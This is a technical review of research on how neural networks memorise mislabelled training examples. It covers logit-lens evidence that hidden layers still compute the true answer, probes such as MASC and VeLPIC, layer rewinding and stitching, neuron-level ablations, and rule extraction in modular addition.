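| Larger | Imbalance falls again | The network with correct labels is more informative |
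| Very large | Imbalance approaches 0 | Both are about equally informative |

Information imbalance therefore also shows double descent, at about the same network widths as the test error. In very large networks, moderate label noise barely changed the penultimate activations of test images, but the ten output scores still differed. Two large networks trained on the same noisy labels had similar penultimate activations, but their scores disagreed more when more labels were wrong. Within a single network, the penultimate activations also predicted the scores less well after training on noisy labels. Most of the effect of label noise on new images thus seems to arise in the output layer of these networks.

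This appears to conflict with the results of Stephenson and colleagues, who found that memorisation also reduced the capacity of test-picture clouds in VGG-16's late hidden layers. Depth may explain the difference, since VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and the networks in the information study have at most four. The shallow networks in Gu and colleagues' experiments also kept many mislabelled pictures near their true class. The two measures differ too, because information imbalance depends on nearest neighbours, which can stay the same while a few outlying pictures make a class harder to separate.

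A low imbalance between two networks also doesn't mean that both have learned useful features. Two wide enough layers with different random weights already give similar neighbours, and the researchers suggest that the activations of very large trained networks come to resemble such random features. They tested this on MNIST by training networks on entirely random labels. With enough weights and training pictures, the networks' activations became less informative than untrained random features, and a classifier trained on them recognised the digits less accurately. Heavy label noise can therefore affect the hidden layer too, even in a very wide network.

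### Within one network or between networks

Comparing a network trained on noisy labels with one trained on correct labels can show how noise affects training, but not whether the noisy network separates correctly labelled pictures from mislabelled ones. For example, label noise might make the activations for both groups 20% shorter. The comparison would detect this change even if nothing separated the two groups. Evidence of separation has to come from comparing correctly labelled and mislabelled training pictures within a single network.

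| Measurement | What it compares | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold capacity (Stephenson and colleagues) | The same mislabelled pictures grouped by true class and by assigned label, within one network | Training |
| Loop lifetime in a fixed set (Sun and colleagues) | Correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures within one network | Training |
| Loop lifetime over the course of training (Sun and colleagues) | Networks trained with different noise rates | Test |
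| Cross-class loops (Zhang and colleagues) | Networks before and after they learn or unlearn wrong labels | Test |
| Information imbalance | Networks trained on different labels or from different random weights, and the last two layers of one network | Test |

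## Whether hidden layers still carry the true label

A network that has memorised the label "ship" for a picture of a frog no longer outputs "frog", but its hidden layers may still represent the frog. After VGG-16 had memorised its wrong labels, its early layers still grouped the pictures by true class. However, frog pictures look somewhat alike even as raw pixels, so an early layer can group them without doing much to recognise a frog. Tasks such as addition give a cleaner test because the network has to compute the answer in steps.

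### Switching and overriding

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how a network handles memorised examples. Under the switching hypothesis, the network has separate mechanisms for applying the rule and retrieving memorised answers, and it skips the rule when an example is mislabelled. Under the overriding hypothesis, the network applies the rule to every example, then replaces the result with a memorised answer if it has one.

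Suppose a network has memorised the false sum 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the true sum is 5485. If the network switches, a probe for the first digit of the true sum should do no better than guessing in any layer. If the network overrides, the probe should detect the 5 in some middle layer, and the 7 should replace it closer to the output.

A successful probe is weaker evidence against switching when the inputs are pictures, because the probe may recognise the frog from pixel information the layer has kept. Even with sums, the network might compute the correct answer, 5, but never use it, and get the memorised answer, 7, from a separate lookup. To find out whether the memorised answer depends on the computed one, experimenters have to disturb the computation and check whether the network gives the memorised answer less often.

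### False sums in a small transformer

Du and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on two tasks, with a small share of wrong answers in the training data. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are single digits and symbols in the addition task. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and fully connected layers then process each token's vector separately.

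| | Four-digit addition | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 1234 + 4321 = 5555 | Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam? |
| Training examples | 40,000 sums | 6,400 questions and 4,000 sentences stating the facts |
| Wrong answers at 5% noise | 2,000 | 320 |
| New examples for testing | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Layers in the network | 4 | 8 |

In a false sum, every digit of the answer is wrong, so the network can't get any part of the answer by adding. The main experiments used 5% noise, and other rates between 2% and 10% gave similar results.

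The addition network learned in the same order as most image classifiers. By step 4,000 it gave the true answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to output the false answers instead. By the end of training it had memorised almost all of them, yet it still solved nearly all new sums. The two-hop network went through the same stages but never gave the true answer to all the mislabelled questions.

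Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the trained addition network. This method feeds the residual stream after a given layer directly into the network's output weights, skipping the remaining layers. The token with the highest score is that layer's provisional answer. The researchers looked only at the first digit because it largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct first digit for a sum whose false answer the network had memorised, the network completed the correct answer almost perfectly.

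At layer 2, the next to last, the provisional answer was the true first digit for about 50% of the false sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. At layer 3, the last, it was the true digit for about 0% and the memorised digit for about 100%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time, so layer 2 contains information about the true sum. The 10% for the memorised digit is not much more than the 7% or so expected by chance if half the provisional answers are true and the rest are spread evenly over the seven other possible digits.

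Overriding predicts this pattern, but the network may have worked out only part of the sum at layer 2. Adding the thousands digits of the two numbers and ignoring any carry would also give the right first digit about 50% of the time.

A trained probe would have been a poor choice here because it could learn which first digit goes with each pair of thousands digits, and so reach 50% on new sums even if the network hadn't worked out the answer. The logit lens has no parameters to train, so it can't learn to add.

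Du and colleagues trained linear probes on the two-hop questions. At layer 5, a probe recovered the true answer for more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, while guessing among the twenty people would be right 5% of the time. They trained the probe on 80% of the mislabelled questions and tested it on the rest, which leaves only 64 test questions at 5% noise. Guessing would get about three of the 64 right, and the probe got about twenty, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance even with so small a test set.

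### Disturbing the computation

The two-hop task has an intermediate result that experimenters can remove. To answer the question about Adam, the network must first identify his mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. A network that has memorised a wrong answer doesn't need to identify Drew, because it could link the answer directly to the wording of the question.

Du and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify the intermediate person from a layer's residual stream, then deleted the directions the probe used. They repeated this for up to three rounds, until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time, and let the network finish its calculation. This substantially lowered the probability the network gave its memorised answers, especially when the deletions were in layer 2. The probability of correct answers to new questions fell more. The memorised answers therefore seem to depend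 partly on the intermediate person, which a separate lookup would not need.

The controls were rather lenient because each removed a single direction, either a random one or the average vector for the intermediate people. A probe that distinguishes twenty people can use up to twenty directions, so removing twenty random directions would have been a stricter comparison.

Du and colleagues also searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections that reproduce nearly all of a network's behaviour on some task. The circuit for memorised answers overlapped heavily with the circuit for correct answers to new examples, and often contained all of it. This fits the view that memorisation builds on the rule. The evidence is weak for addition, though, because the memorisation circuit included a very large share of the network's connections and would overlap with almost any other circuit.

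Another experiment blocked attention heads by making each token attend only to itself. In the two-hop network, four heads read the person and the two relations named in the question. Blocking them badly damaged correct answers to new questions but did less harm to memorised answers. In the addition network, blocking the heads that read the thousands digits mainly harmed correct sums. Blocking the heads that read the hundreds digits harmed correct sums only mildly, and harmed memorised answers about as much as blocking the thousands-digit heads did.

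The damage is milder than it should be if the network looked up each answer using the whole question as a key, because losing any part of the key should then make the lookup fail. Du and colleagues take this to suggest that many parts of the input, along with intermediate results, each contribute to a memorised answer, so the network can often retrieve the answer when one contribution is missing.

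### Neurons with exceptions

To find out what memorisation changes in individual neurons, Du and colleagues compared the final addition network with a copy saved before it memorised the false sums. One of their examples is the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108, whose true answer is 7564. The neuron that mattered most for memorising it was originally active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It kept roughly this pattern in the final network, but its output for this one sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. The drop weakened the support for the true answer and helped the network output the false one.

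Du and colleagues call this an "outlier heuristic", meaning that the neuron follows a rough rule and memorisation adds exceptions to it. To test how much these exceptions matter, they replaced the outputs of a whole layer of neurons in the final network with those from the earlier copy. In the higher layers, this greatly weakened the memorised answers and had little effect on new sums. Lower layers mattered less.

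None of the neurons in these examples responds only to mislabelled sums. The change is also specific to individual sums, so it could cancel out in a comparison of average activations.

### Reading the true class from image networks

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) looked for the true class in image networks trained on noisy labels for up to 500 epochs. Their probe, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC), works on one layer at a time.

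1. Collect the activations of all the training pictures labelled "frog", whether or not they show frogs, and add the negative of each activation.
2. Find the perpendicular directions along which these points vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variation. Together they span the "frog" subspace.
3. Do the same for every other label.
4. Project a new picture's activation onto each subspace, measure the angle between the activation and its projection, and choose the class with the smallest angle.

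For example, take a layer with three neurons, in which the "frog" subspace contains all vectors of the form (x, y, 0) and the "ship" subspace all vectors (0, y, z). A picture with the activation (2, 2, 1) projects to (2, 2, 0) in the "frog" subspace and (0, 2, 1) in the "ship" subspace. The angles between the activation and these projections are 19° and 42°, so the probe labels the picture "frog".

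The probe never receives a true label, but it can still recover the true class, because frogs remain the largest group among the pictures labelled "frog" even when 72% of labels are wrong.

The table shows how much higher the probe's test accuracy was than the network's, as a percentage of the network's accuracy. The figures are for the layer where the probe did best. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

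| Network and data | 18% of labels wrong | 36% wrong | 54% wrong | 72% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 32% | 75% | 160% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 24% | 47% | 65% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 7% | 34% | 85% | 189% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 6% | 27% | 60% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4% | 20% | 67% | 119% |

With 72% of the MNIST labels wrong, the network classified 34% of the test digits correctly, and the probe classified over 80%.

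Mislabelled training pictures provide more direct evidence than test pictures, which have no wrong labels to override. With 36% of the MNIST training labels wrong, a probe on a middle layer gave the true class for over 90% of the training digits. Even if it was right about all of the 64% that were correctly labelled, it must also have given the true class for at least 26 of every 36 mislabelled digits, or 72%, although the network had been trained to output something else for them.

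### What an untrained network already provides

A well-known weakness of probes is that an accurate one may have learned the classes itself. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, whose work made linear probes a standard tool, avoided networks that had fitted random labels and wrote that probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless" in such networks.

In one experiment, Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a fully connected network on MNIST with every label redrawn at random, then built the MASC probe's subspaces from the true labels. The probe classified 95% of test digits correctly, although the network's own accuracy was at chance. The random training labels contained no information about the digits, so the probe's accuracy came from the true labels used to build it and from the shapes of the digits.

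The probes in the table had only noisy labels, but those labels still contain information about the true classes. Running the same probe on a network with random weights shows what training adds. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) made this comparison in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, which followed the probes from the start of training.

Before training, the networks performed at chance, but the MASC probe was already well above it. In most networks, MASC accuracy then rose along with the network's own and peaked at about the same time. Later, the network's test accuracy fell steeply, while MASC accuracy in the best layers fell less and levelled off higher. The gap between the two opened in these networks because the hidden layers kept more of what they had learned early on than the output did.

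On the early layers of ResNet-18, however, MASC was already more accurate before training than the network ever became when trained with many wrong labels, and its accuracy hardly changed afterwards. Each of these layers has 16,384 outputs, which may preserve enough of the image for MASC to do the classification itself.

For each network, Ketha and Ramaswamy also compared the best layer after training with the best layer before training. Training improved MASC accuracy whenever few labels were wrong, but not always when many were. With 72% of labels wrong, MASC was more accurate on the untrained versions of both fully connected networks. The 160% gain on MNIST is therefore a real improvement over the network's output, but it isn't evidence that the trained hidden layers had learned anything useful.

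MASC is also more flexible than a linear probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy proved that it compares sums of squared dot products, which makes it quadratic, so it can find classes that the network's linear output layer cannot separate. They therefore designed a linear alternative, VeLPIC, which represents each class by a single vector, the main direction of its activations, and chooses the class whose vector gives the largest projection. VeLPIC was often more accurate than MASC, especially with many wrong labels, though it did much worse in the early layers of ResNet-18. On one large image network with 80% of labels redrawn, VeLPIC, like MASC, was more accurate before the network was trained than after.

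Ketha and Ramaswamy trained a standard linear probe on the noisy labels by gradient descent. In many layers, it was less accurate than MASC and VeLPIC. In most networks, its accuracy declined along with the network's in at least one layer. They suspect that training such a probe to fit wrong labels makes it learn them, as the network did. If so, a probe that fits its training labels too closely can also miss the true class when the layer still carries it.

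### Making the network output the true label

Another objection is that a network may not use the information a probe finds. VeLPIC can directly test whether the network could use it, because VeLPIC's class vectors have the same form as the output layer's weights. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the output weights with these vectors, set the biases to zero and left the hidden layers unchanged.

Late in training, this immediately raised test accuracy in most networks to the level of the probe. In the networks where they also checked training accuracy, the share of noisy labels that the network reproduced settled near the share that were correct, as expected if the network now gave most mislabelled pictures their true class. The last hidden layer had therefore kept the true class in a form the output layer could use, and much of the overriding of the true class happened in the output weights.

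The edit failed in ResNet-18, where it lowered test accuracy when few labels were wrong. When Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks at epoch 40 and then continued training on the noisy labels, the gain in test accuracy shrank in many cases.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, changed the hidden layers instead. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels wrong until it fitted every label. They calculated each layer's Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change to the weights in a given direction affects the network's output. Because the matrix is an average over examples, a direction that helps to recognise frogs scores high, since it affects the output for many pictures, and one that stores a single picture's wrong label scores low. Bernstein and colleagues then kept only the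 part of a layer's weights that lay along the highest-scoring directions.

Before the deletion, the network gave the wrong label for every mislabelled picture. Editing the first layer made it give the true label at a rate well above chance, although it still gave some memorised labels. The same edit worked in a late convolutional layer when the matrix was computed from correctly labelled pictures alone. Including mislabelled pictures made the edit separate the two kinds of label less well, so someone using the method on a real dataset would need some pictures with trustworthy labels.

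This experiment needs no probe because the network itself outputs the true label. But it can't distinguish switching from overriding. If a network did switch to a separate lookup, breaking that lookup would presumably make the network fall back on the rule and output "frog" too. Du and colleagues' replacement of neuron outputs has the same problem, as does the frequency filtering that Liu and Lu used to recover the rule for modular addition. Ketha and Ramaswamy's edit is more informative because it leaves any switch in the hidden layers in place. The logit lens is better still because it doesn't change the network.

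### Hidden layers and output layer during double descent

If much of the overriding happens in the output layer, test accuracy may fall while the hidden layers still separate the true classes well. Chou and colleagues tracked the hidden layers and output layer of a ResNet-18 for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, with 0%, 10% or 20% of labels wrong. At logarithmically spaced points in training, they fitted a new linear probe to the penultimate activations, using strong weight decay to discourage it from memorising individual images.

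In the networks trained with label noise, the probe identified the true class more accurately than the network did, for both training and test pictures, so the output layer was making poor use of the activations it received. The hidden layers also got worse. While test accuracy was falling, the classes became harder to tell apart and the probe stopped improving. These signs and the dip in test accuracy were clearer with 20% of labels wrong than with 10%.

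Ketha and Ramaswamy got a different result for the same type of network. None of their probes on the later layers of ResNet-18 did better than the network itself. Chou and colleagues used a different optimiser, trained their network on randomly cropped and flipped pictures, and gave their probe much stronger weight decay than an ordinary linear probe has. Any of these differences might explain the conflict. Fitting the same probe to both networks would at least show whether the probe is responsible.

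### Pretrained language models

The evidence for overriding in language tasks comes mostly from very small transformers. Du and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, but started from random weights. The logit lens again showed the true answer in earlier layers and the memorised one in later layers, so size alone doesn't remove the effect, at least up to that size. But this network had been trained only on correct and false sums, while a pretrained model would already be able to add.

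*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a particular task. The study fine-tuned GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the training answers wrong. Each model trained with some wrong answers had a counterpart fine-tuned on correct answers.

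Fine-tuning on wrong labels lowered test accuracy much more in some models than in others. With 40% of sentiment labels flipped, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7% for Qwen2-0.5B and from 94.1% to 85.1% for Llama-2-7B. With 30% flipped, Llama-2-7B reached 95.1%, slightly above its accuracy with correct labels.

The study then compared each noisy model with its counterpart, layer by layer. It used linear probes for sentiment and the logit lens for the other two tasks, and a score for how similarly two models arrange the same examples in a layer. The early layers stayed very similar. The later layers, which contained more information about the task, generally changed more, except for translation in Qwen2-0.5B. Activations also shifted for test examples whose predictions had not changed.

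Overriding would produce changes in the late layers, but the study doesn't test whether it happens, because it measured activations for correctly labelled test examples rather than the mislabelled examples the models had trained on. A model might change mostly in its late layers because it had memorised wrong answers there, or because it had learned the task less well.

The other experiments leave the same gap. Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test transformers, and Du and colleagues studied at most 10% noise in models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. Models that write out their reasoning could recompute the true answer in text, which might make a memorised answer harder to keep. A fairly simple direct test would be to fine-tune a large pretrained model on a known set of false sums until it reproduced them, then use the logit lens to check whether the true sums still appeared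 in its middle layers.

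## Whether memorisation uses its own layers, neurons or subnetworks

Nothing in a picture predicts a random wrong label, so a network that learns the label must store it in its weights. Researchers have looked for where it is stored by changing part of a trained network and checking whether it still outputs "ship" for a picture of a frog that was labelled "ship" in training. They have changed whole layers, single neurons and directions that run across many neurons. They have mostly not found a layer that holds the wrong labels by itself, and the evidence for neurons that specialise in memorisation is weaker than it first appears.

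### Rewinding and retraining a layer

After their gradient measurements did not single out any layer, Maini and colleagues changed the layers directly. They trained two residual networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small image transformer with 10% of the labels wrong, and saved the weights after every epoch. They then rewound individual layers of the trained network by replacing one layer's weights with those from an earlier epoch. If that layer alone stored the wrong labels, the network should no longer predict them.

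Rewinding the last layers to their weights from an earlier epoch hardly affected the network's ability to reproduce the wrong labels, even when the whole network had reproduced fewer than 20% of them at that epoch. Some other layers did matter, but they differed between architectures and were largely the same layers that mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

Many researchers had expected the last layers to matter most for memorisation. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, call this the dominant hypothesis from image classification and note that findings conflict. Much of its support came from Baldock and colleagues' work on prediction depth and from Stephenson and colleagues, who recovered most of VGG-16's lost test accuracy by resetting its last convolutional layer. Stephenson and colleagues redrew half the training labels and tested the network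 on new pictures, whereas Maini and colleagues' resetting experiment used a tenth wrong labels and tested the memorised pictures themselves. A network might recover accuracy on new pictures and still keep many of its memorised labels.

Rewinding one layer at a time can also miss labels that several layers store together. In a residual network, shortcut connections add each layer's output to what came before. Suppose a frog image is mislabelled "ship", its frog score is 5, and eight layers each add 1 to its ship score. If rewinding a layer to an early state removes its contribution, rewinding any one of them still leaves the ship score higher, at 7 to 5. Rewinding four lowers the ship score to 4, and the network outputs "frog".

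A rewound layer may also no longer fit the layers around it, a problem Maini and colleagues addressed with a retraining experiment. They reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and trained that layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled examples only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave the wrong labels for nearly all the mislabelled examples. Retraining included no mislabelled examples, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce those labels.

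This is easy to understand for a late layer. If the earlier layers already represent the frog similarly to ships, a new output layer that learned the ship class only from real ships will classify the frog as a ship. The result is more surprising for an early layer, because its replacement must give the later layers the same details of the frog as before.

The experiment supports a conclusion only when the network predicts the wrong labels again after a layer is retrained. If it doesn't, the original layer may have stored those labels, or the retrained layer may fit the correctly labelled digits in a way that doesn't work with what the other layers have memorised. In one MNIST network, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% while the fifth layer was retraining, then ended below 10%.

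Maini and colleagues repeated the test without label noise, using atypical pictures that networks tend to get wrong unless they train on them. Retraining any single layer on typical pictures restored 100% accuracy on the atypical ones. This is weaker evidence about where networks store memorised examples than the result for mislabelled pictures, because the atypical pictures have correct labels and the retrained network may have classified some of them using the general rule.

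### Transplants and stitches

One can also replace a layer with one from a network that never trained on wrong labels, rather than with an earlier version of the same layer. Fan and Li (2026), in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, did this with ResNet-18, whose layers form four stages. They copied stages from a network trained on correct labels into one trained on noisy labels, without further training. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

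| Labels used to train the noisy network | First stage | Last stage | First two stages | Last two stages and output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric noise | −48.8 | −44.6 | −49.0 | −46.1 |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 17% wrong | −71.8 | −67.6 | −73.9 | −62.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric noise | −39.9 | −39.5 | −40.0 | −39.7 |
| CIFAR-100, human labels, 40% wrong | −51.9 | −51.9 | −52.5 | −51.5 |

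Every transplant did severe damage, but late transplants usually did less than early ones. Fan and Li call the procedure harsh and rely only on this order. The same order appeared in 17 of 22 comparisons on five other architectures, but the difference was below one percentage point in 14 of the 22.

The damage probably has little to do with memorisation. Neurons in the same position take on different roles in networks that start from different random weights. Neuron 17 might respond to fur in one network and to water in the other, so a layer trained in one can't use activations from the other. On CIFAR-100, the four transplants in each row did almost exactly the same damage, as expected if all of them reduced the network to near guessing. Differences of this size are very weak evidence of which stage holds the wrong labels.

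Model stitching gets around the mismatch. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* defines it as connecting the lower layers of one frozen network to the upper layers of another through a simple extra layer, and training only that layer. The extra layer can learn, for example, that neuron 17 in one network corresponds to neuron 230 in the other.

Gupta, Saha and Rai (2026), in *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching*, used stitching to compare networks trained on partly wrong labels (noisy) with networks trained on correct ones (clean). They tested a small convolutional network and three sizes of ResNet on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Removing the influence of wrong labels from a noisy network's early layers greatly reduced memorisation and improved accuracy on new images. Doing this up to a certain depth made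 the network generalise about as well as a clean one. When the early layers were noisy and the deeper layers clean, the network could no longer memorise perfectly.

Gupta, Saha and Rai conclude that deeper layers play the dominant role in memorisation. But early layers also play a substantial part in their results, since cleaning those layers alone removed most of the memorisation. Perhaps the deeper layers recognise a particular mislabelled frog by small details that only the noisy early layers pass on. The results can also be consistent with those of Maini and colleagues, who changed one layer at a time. In the eight-layer example, changing one layer leaves the wrong label in place, but changing four removes it.

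### Late appearance and early storage

Activation measurements make the late layers look more important than the weight experiments do. Fan and Li tested whether each mislabelled picture's activation was closer to the average for its true class or the average for its assigned label. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 29.0% of mislabelled pictures were closer to the assigned label's average in the first stage, and 99.7% were in the last. On CIFAR-100, the share rose from 28.3% to 98.9%. Most of the other architectures reached similar levels, but in MobileNetV2, a compact network, the share in the last stage was only 20.9% on CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate.

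If a frog mislabelled as a ship is grouped with the ships by the last stage, the change may have built up over several earlier layers, as with prediction depth, and not come from the last stage's weights alone. *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* measured how much usable information activations contain about labels. It found that all layers began to memorise under label noise, and that the early layers settled sooner than the deep ones.

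### Five neurons and sixteen neurons

A few neurons spread across several layers might hold the wrong labels, even if no single layer does. Maini and colleagues looked for such neurons in a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. In convolutional layers, they counted each channel (one filter's output over the whole picture) as a neuron. For a frog labelled "ship", their search works as follows.

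1. Use gradients to find the neuron that matters most for the label "ship" on this picture and least for the predictions on a random batch of training pictures.
2. Set that neuron's output to zero.
3. Repeat until the network no longer outputs "ship".

They averaged the network's output over five copies of the picture, each with random noise added, so that the search could not exploit the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in one exact input. They ran the search on 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled pictures.

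Maini and colleagues had to remove an average of 5.1 neurons to change the prediction for a mislabelled picture, and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled pictures, removing fewer than ten was enough. The neurons whose removal changed the prediction were spread over several layers, in similar proportions for both kinds of picture. Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of neurons, scattered through the network, are responsible for memorising each wrong label.

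The same result would appear without any such neurons if predictions for mislabelled examples were more fragile. In the two-patch model of signal and noise, the score in favour of the assigned label is γ + ρ for a correctly labelled example and ρ − γ for a mislabelled one, where γ is the contribution of the general rule and ρ that of the memorised details. Suppose γ is 2, and ρ is 1 for a correctly labelled frog and 3 for a mislabelled one, so the scores are 3 and 1. If each removal lowers either score by 0.2, the correctly labelled frog's score reaches zero after 15 removals and the mislabelled frog's after five. The inputs are invented, but these counts are close to the measured averages, even though the same filters in the model carry both the rule and the memorised details.

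The curvature of the loss also suggests that memorised examples are fragile. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, explain that these examples tend to lie where the loss curves sharply, so a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. Removing almost any neuron that affects such an example could have the same effect.

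The search also widens the gap because it avoids neurons that matter for other training pictures. The neurons that do most to identify a correctly labelled frog also help with thousands of other frogs, so the search skips them and has to remove a larger number of less important ones. The figure of 15.7 is therefore not the number of neurons that a correct prediction depends on. Accuracy on the remaining training pictures was about 10% higher after removals for mislabelled pictures than after removals for correctly labelled ones, but the removals for mislabelled pictures involved only a third as many neurons.

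Comparing mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures with the same margin between the two highest scores would help settle the question. If the mislabelled ones still needed far fewer removals, fragility could not be the whole explanation. Knowing what the network outputs after the removals would also help. If the removals had deleted a stored label and left the rule intact, the frog labelled "ship" should go back to "frog" rather than to a third class.

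### Assigning neurons to the task

Maini and colleagues also designed a training method that gives memorisation its own neurons. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. In their version, example-tied dropout, a fixed share of each layer's neurons stays on for every picture. The method also assigns each training picture a small set of the remaining neurons, and only those switch on when the network trains on that picture. With 50,000 training pictures, many pictures share neurons. After training, the experimenter switches off all the neurons assigned to pictures.

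The table shows accuracy in ResNet-9 before and after this final step, with 10% of the training labels wrong.

| Dataset | Correctly labelled examples | Mislabelled examples, assigned label | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

These numbers understate how many wrong labels the network loses, because some of the remaining matches are accidental. If the network predicts the true class as often for mislabelled pictures as for test pictures, and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it should match 1.9% of the wrong labels by chance on CIFAR-10, 1.2% on SVHN and 0.1% on MNIST.

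Without its example-tied neurons, the network also stopped predicting the original labels of some pictures that Maini and colleagues had not relabelled. Most of these pictures were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset, so the neurons had stored more than the wrong labels the researchers added.

The opposing gradients may explain why the method works. When training changes an always-active neuron to fit a frog labelled "ship", the gradients from thousands of correctly labelled frogs push the neuron's weights back. A neuron that is active only for this frog and a few other pictures receives much less opposing gradient, so it can store the label more easily.

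The result did not depend on a precise balance between the two kinds of neuron. Across 12 settings on CIFAR-10, the network reproduced between 2.8% and 6.9% of the wrong labels after the final step, and the share was highest when more neurons were always on. Restricting the network was not enough on its own, since a network with ordinary dropout still reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels and a sparse network, with most of its weights removed, reproduced 99.8%.

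Example-tied dropout shows that a network can confine memorisation to chosen neurons when it is trained to do so. In ordinary training, every neuron is available for every picture and the gradients don't reserve any for wrong labels, so the experiment can't show whether a normal network separates memorisation this way. The results with ordinary dropout suggest that switching neurons off at random isn't enough to let an experimenter remove memorised wrong labels afterwards.

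### Extracting a rule from a network full of wrong answers

In image classification, nobody can write down the exact rule a network should learn, which makes it hard to separate the rule from the memorised labels. Liu and Lu avoided this problem by training a network on addition modulo 113, where the rule has a known form. For inputs a and b, each neuron in the network's single hidden layer computes ReLU(u[a] + v[b]), then multiplies the result by w[c] to give its contribution to the score for answer c. Each neuron therefore has three lists of 113 weights, one for a, one for b and one for c.

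For neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU, theorists have worked out an ideal solution. All three lists of a neuron follow cosine waves with the same frequency k:

u[a] = cos(2πka/113 + α), v[b] = cos(2πkb/113 + β), w[c] = cos(2πkc/113 + α + β).

Squaring u[a] + v[b] gives several terms, including cos(2πk(a + b)/113 + α + β). Multiplying this one by w[c] produces a term proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum only when c is the correct answer. The other terms depend on the phases α and β, and they cancel in a sum over neurons with many different phases. With k = 40, for example, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and −0.61 for an answer that is off by one.

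ReLU networks trained on correct answers also develop wave-like weights. Liu and Lu therefore suspected that a ReLU network trained on wrong answers might carry the rule in one wave per neuron and the memorised answers in the rest of its weights. They found the strongest frequency in each neuron's list w and removed every other frequency from all three lists.

This frequency filtering restored near-perfect accuracy on new sums even after training with 80% wrong answers, although the unfiltered network performed badly. A network using only the leftover frequencies still reproduced many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new sums. So the original network had learned to add, but the memorised answers had hidden this ability.

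As with the mislabelled frogs, the correct answer is still the most likely, with a probability of 1 in 5 compared with 1 in 140 for any particular wrong answer. The correct answers all push the weights towards the same rule, whereas the wrong ones have no rule in common.

The filter forces every neuron into the shape of the known solution, but that is not enough to put the rule into the network. The solution also requires the phase of w to equal the sum of the phases of u and v, and the filter leaves the phases unchanged. In a network with random weights the phases would be unrelated, so filtering it would not produce addition. Liu and Lu found that the phases in the trained networks approximately satisfied this condition. They also replaced ReLU after training with squaring, or with a mirror image of ReLU. Accuracy on new sums stayed the same or improved while accuracy on the memorised wrong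 answers fell, so the rule seems to survive changes that damage the memorised answers.

Because ReLU is not linear, the outputs of the two filtered networks do not add up to the output of the original. To use the filter, the experimenter must also know the form of the rule in advance, and no such formula exists for recognising images of frogs. Liu and Lu applied the same idea to a transformer, but again for arithmetic.

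### Dividing the neurons into two groups

Liu and Lu also tried a method that does not require knowing the rule. It leaves each neuron whole and sorts the neurons into a group for the rule and a group for the wrong answers.

1. Give each neuron a score. One option, its strength, is its largest output weight multiplied by the largest activation that its input weights could produce. Another measures how closely its output weights follow a single wave, and equals 1 for one frequency and 1/n for n equally strong ones.
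2. Rank the neurons from highest to lowest. Starting at the top, add them to an empty network one at a time and measure accuracy on sums held back for this purpose. Keep the set with the best accuracy as the group for the rule.
3. Start again at the bottom of the ranking. Add neurons until the network reproduces a chosen share of the wrong answers, and keep these as the group for memorisation.

In sufficiently wide networks, the two groups did not overlap. This is weak evidence for separate subnetworks, because the groups grow from opposite ends of one ranking and overlap only if their combined size exceeds the number of neurons in the network. The result means that the low-scoring neurons are enough to reproduce the wrong answers, but the high-scoring neurons might have memorised many of them as well.

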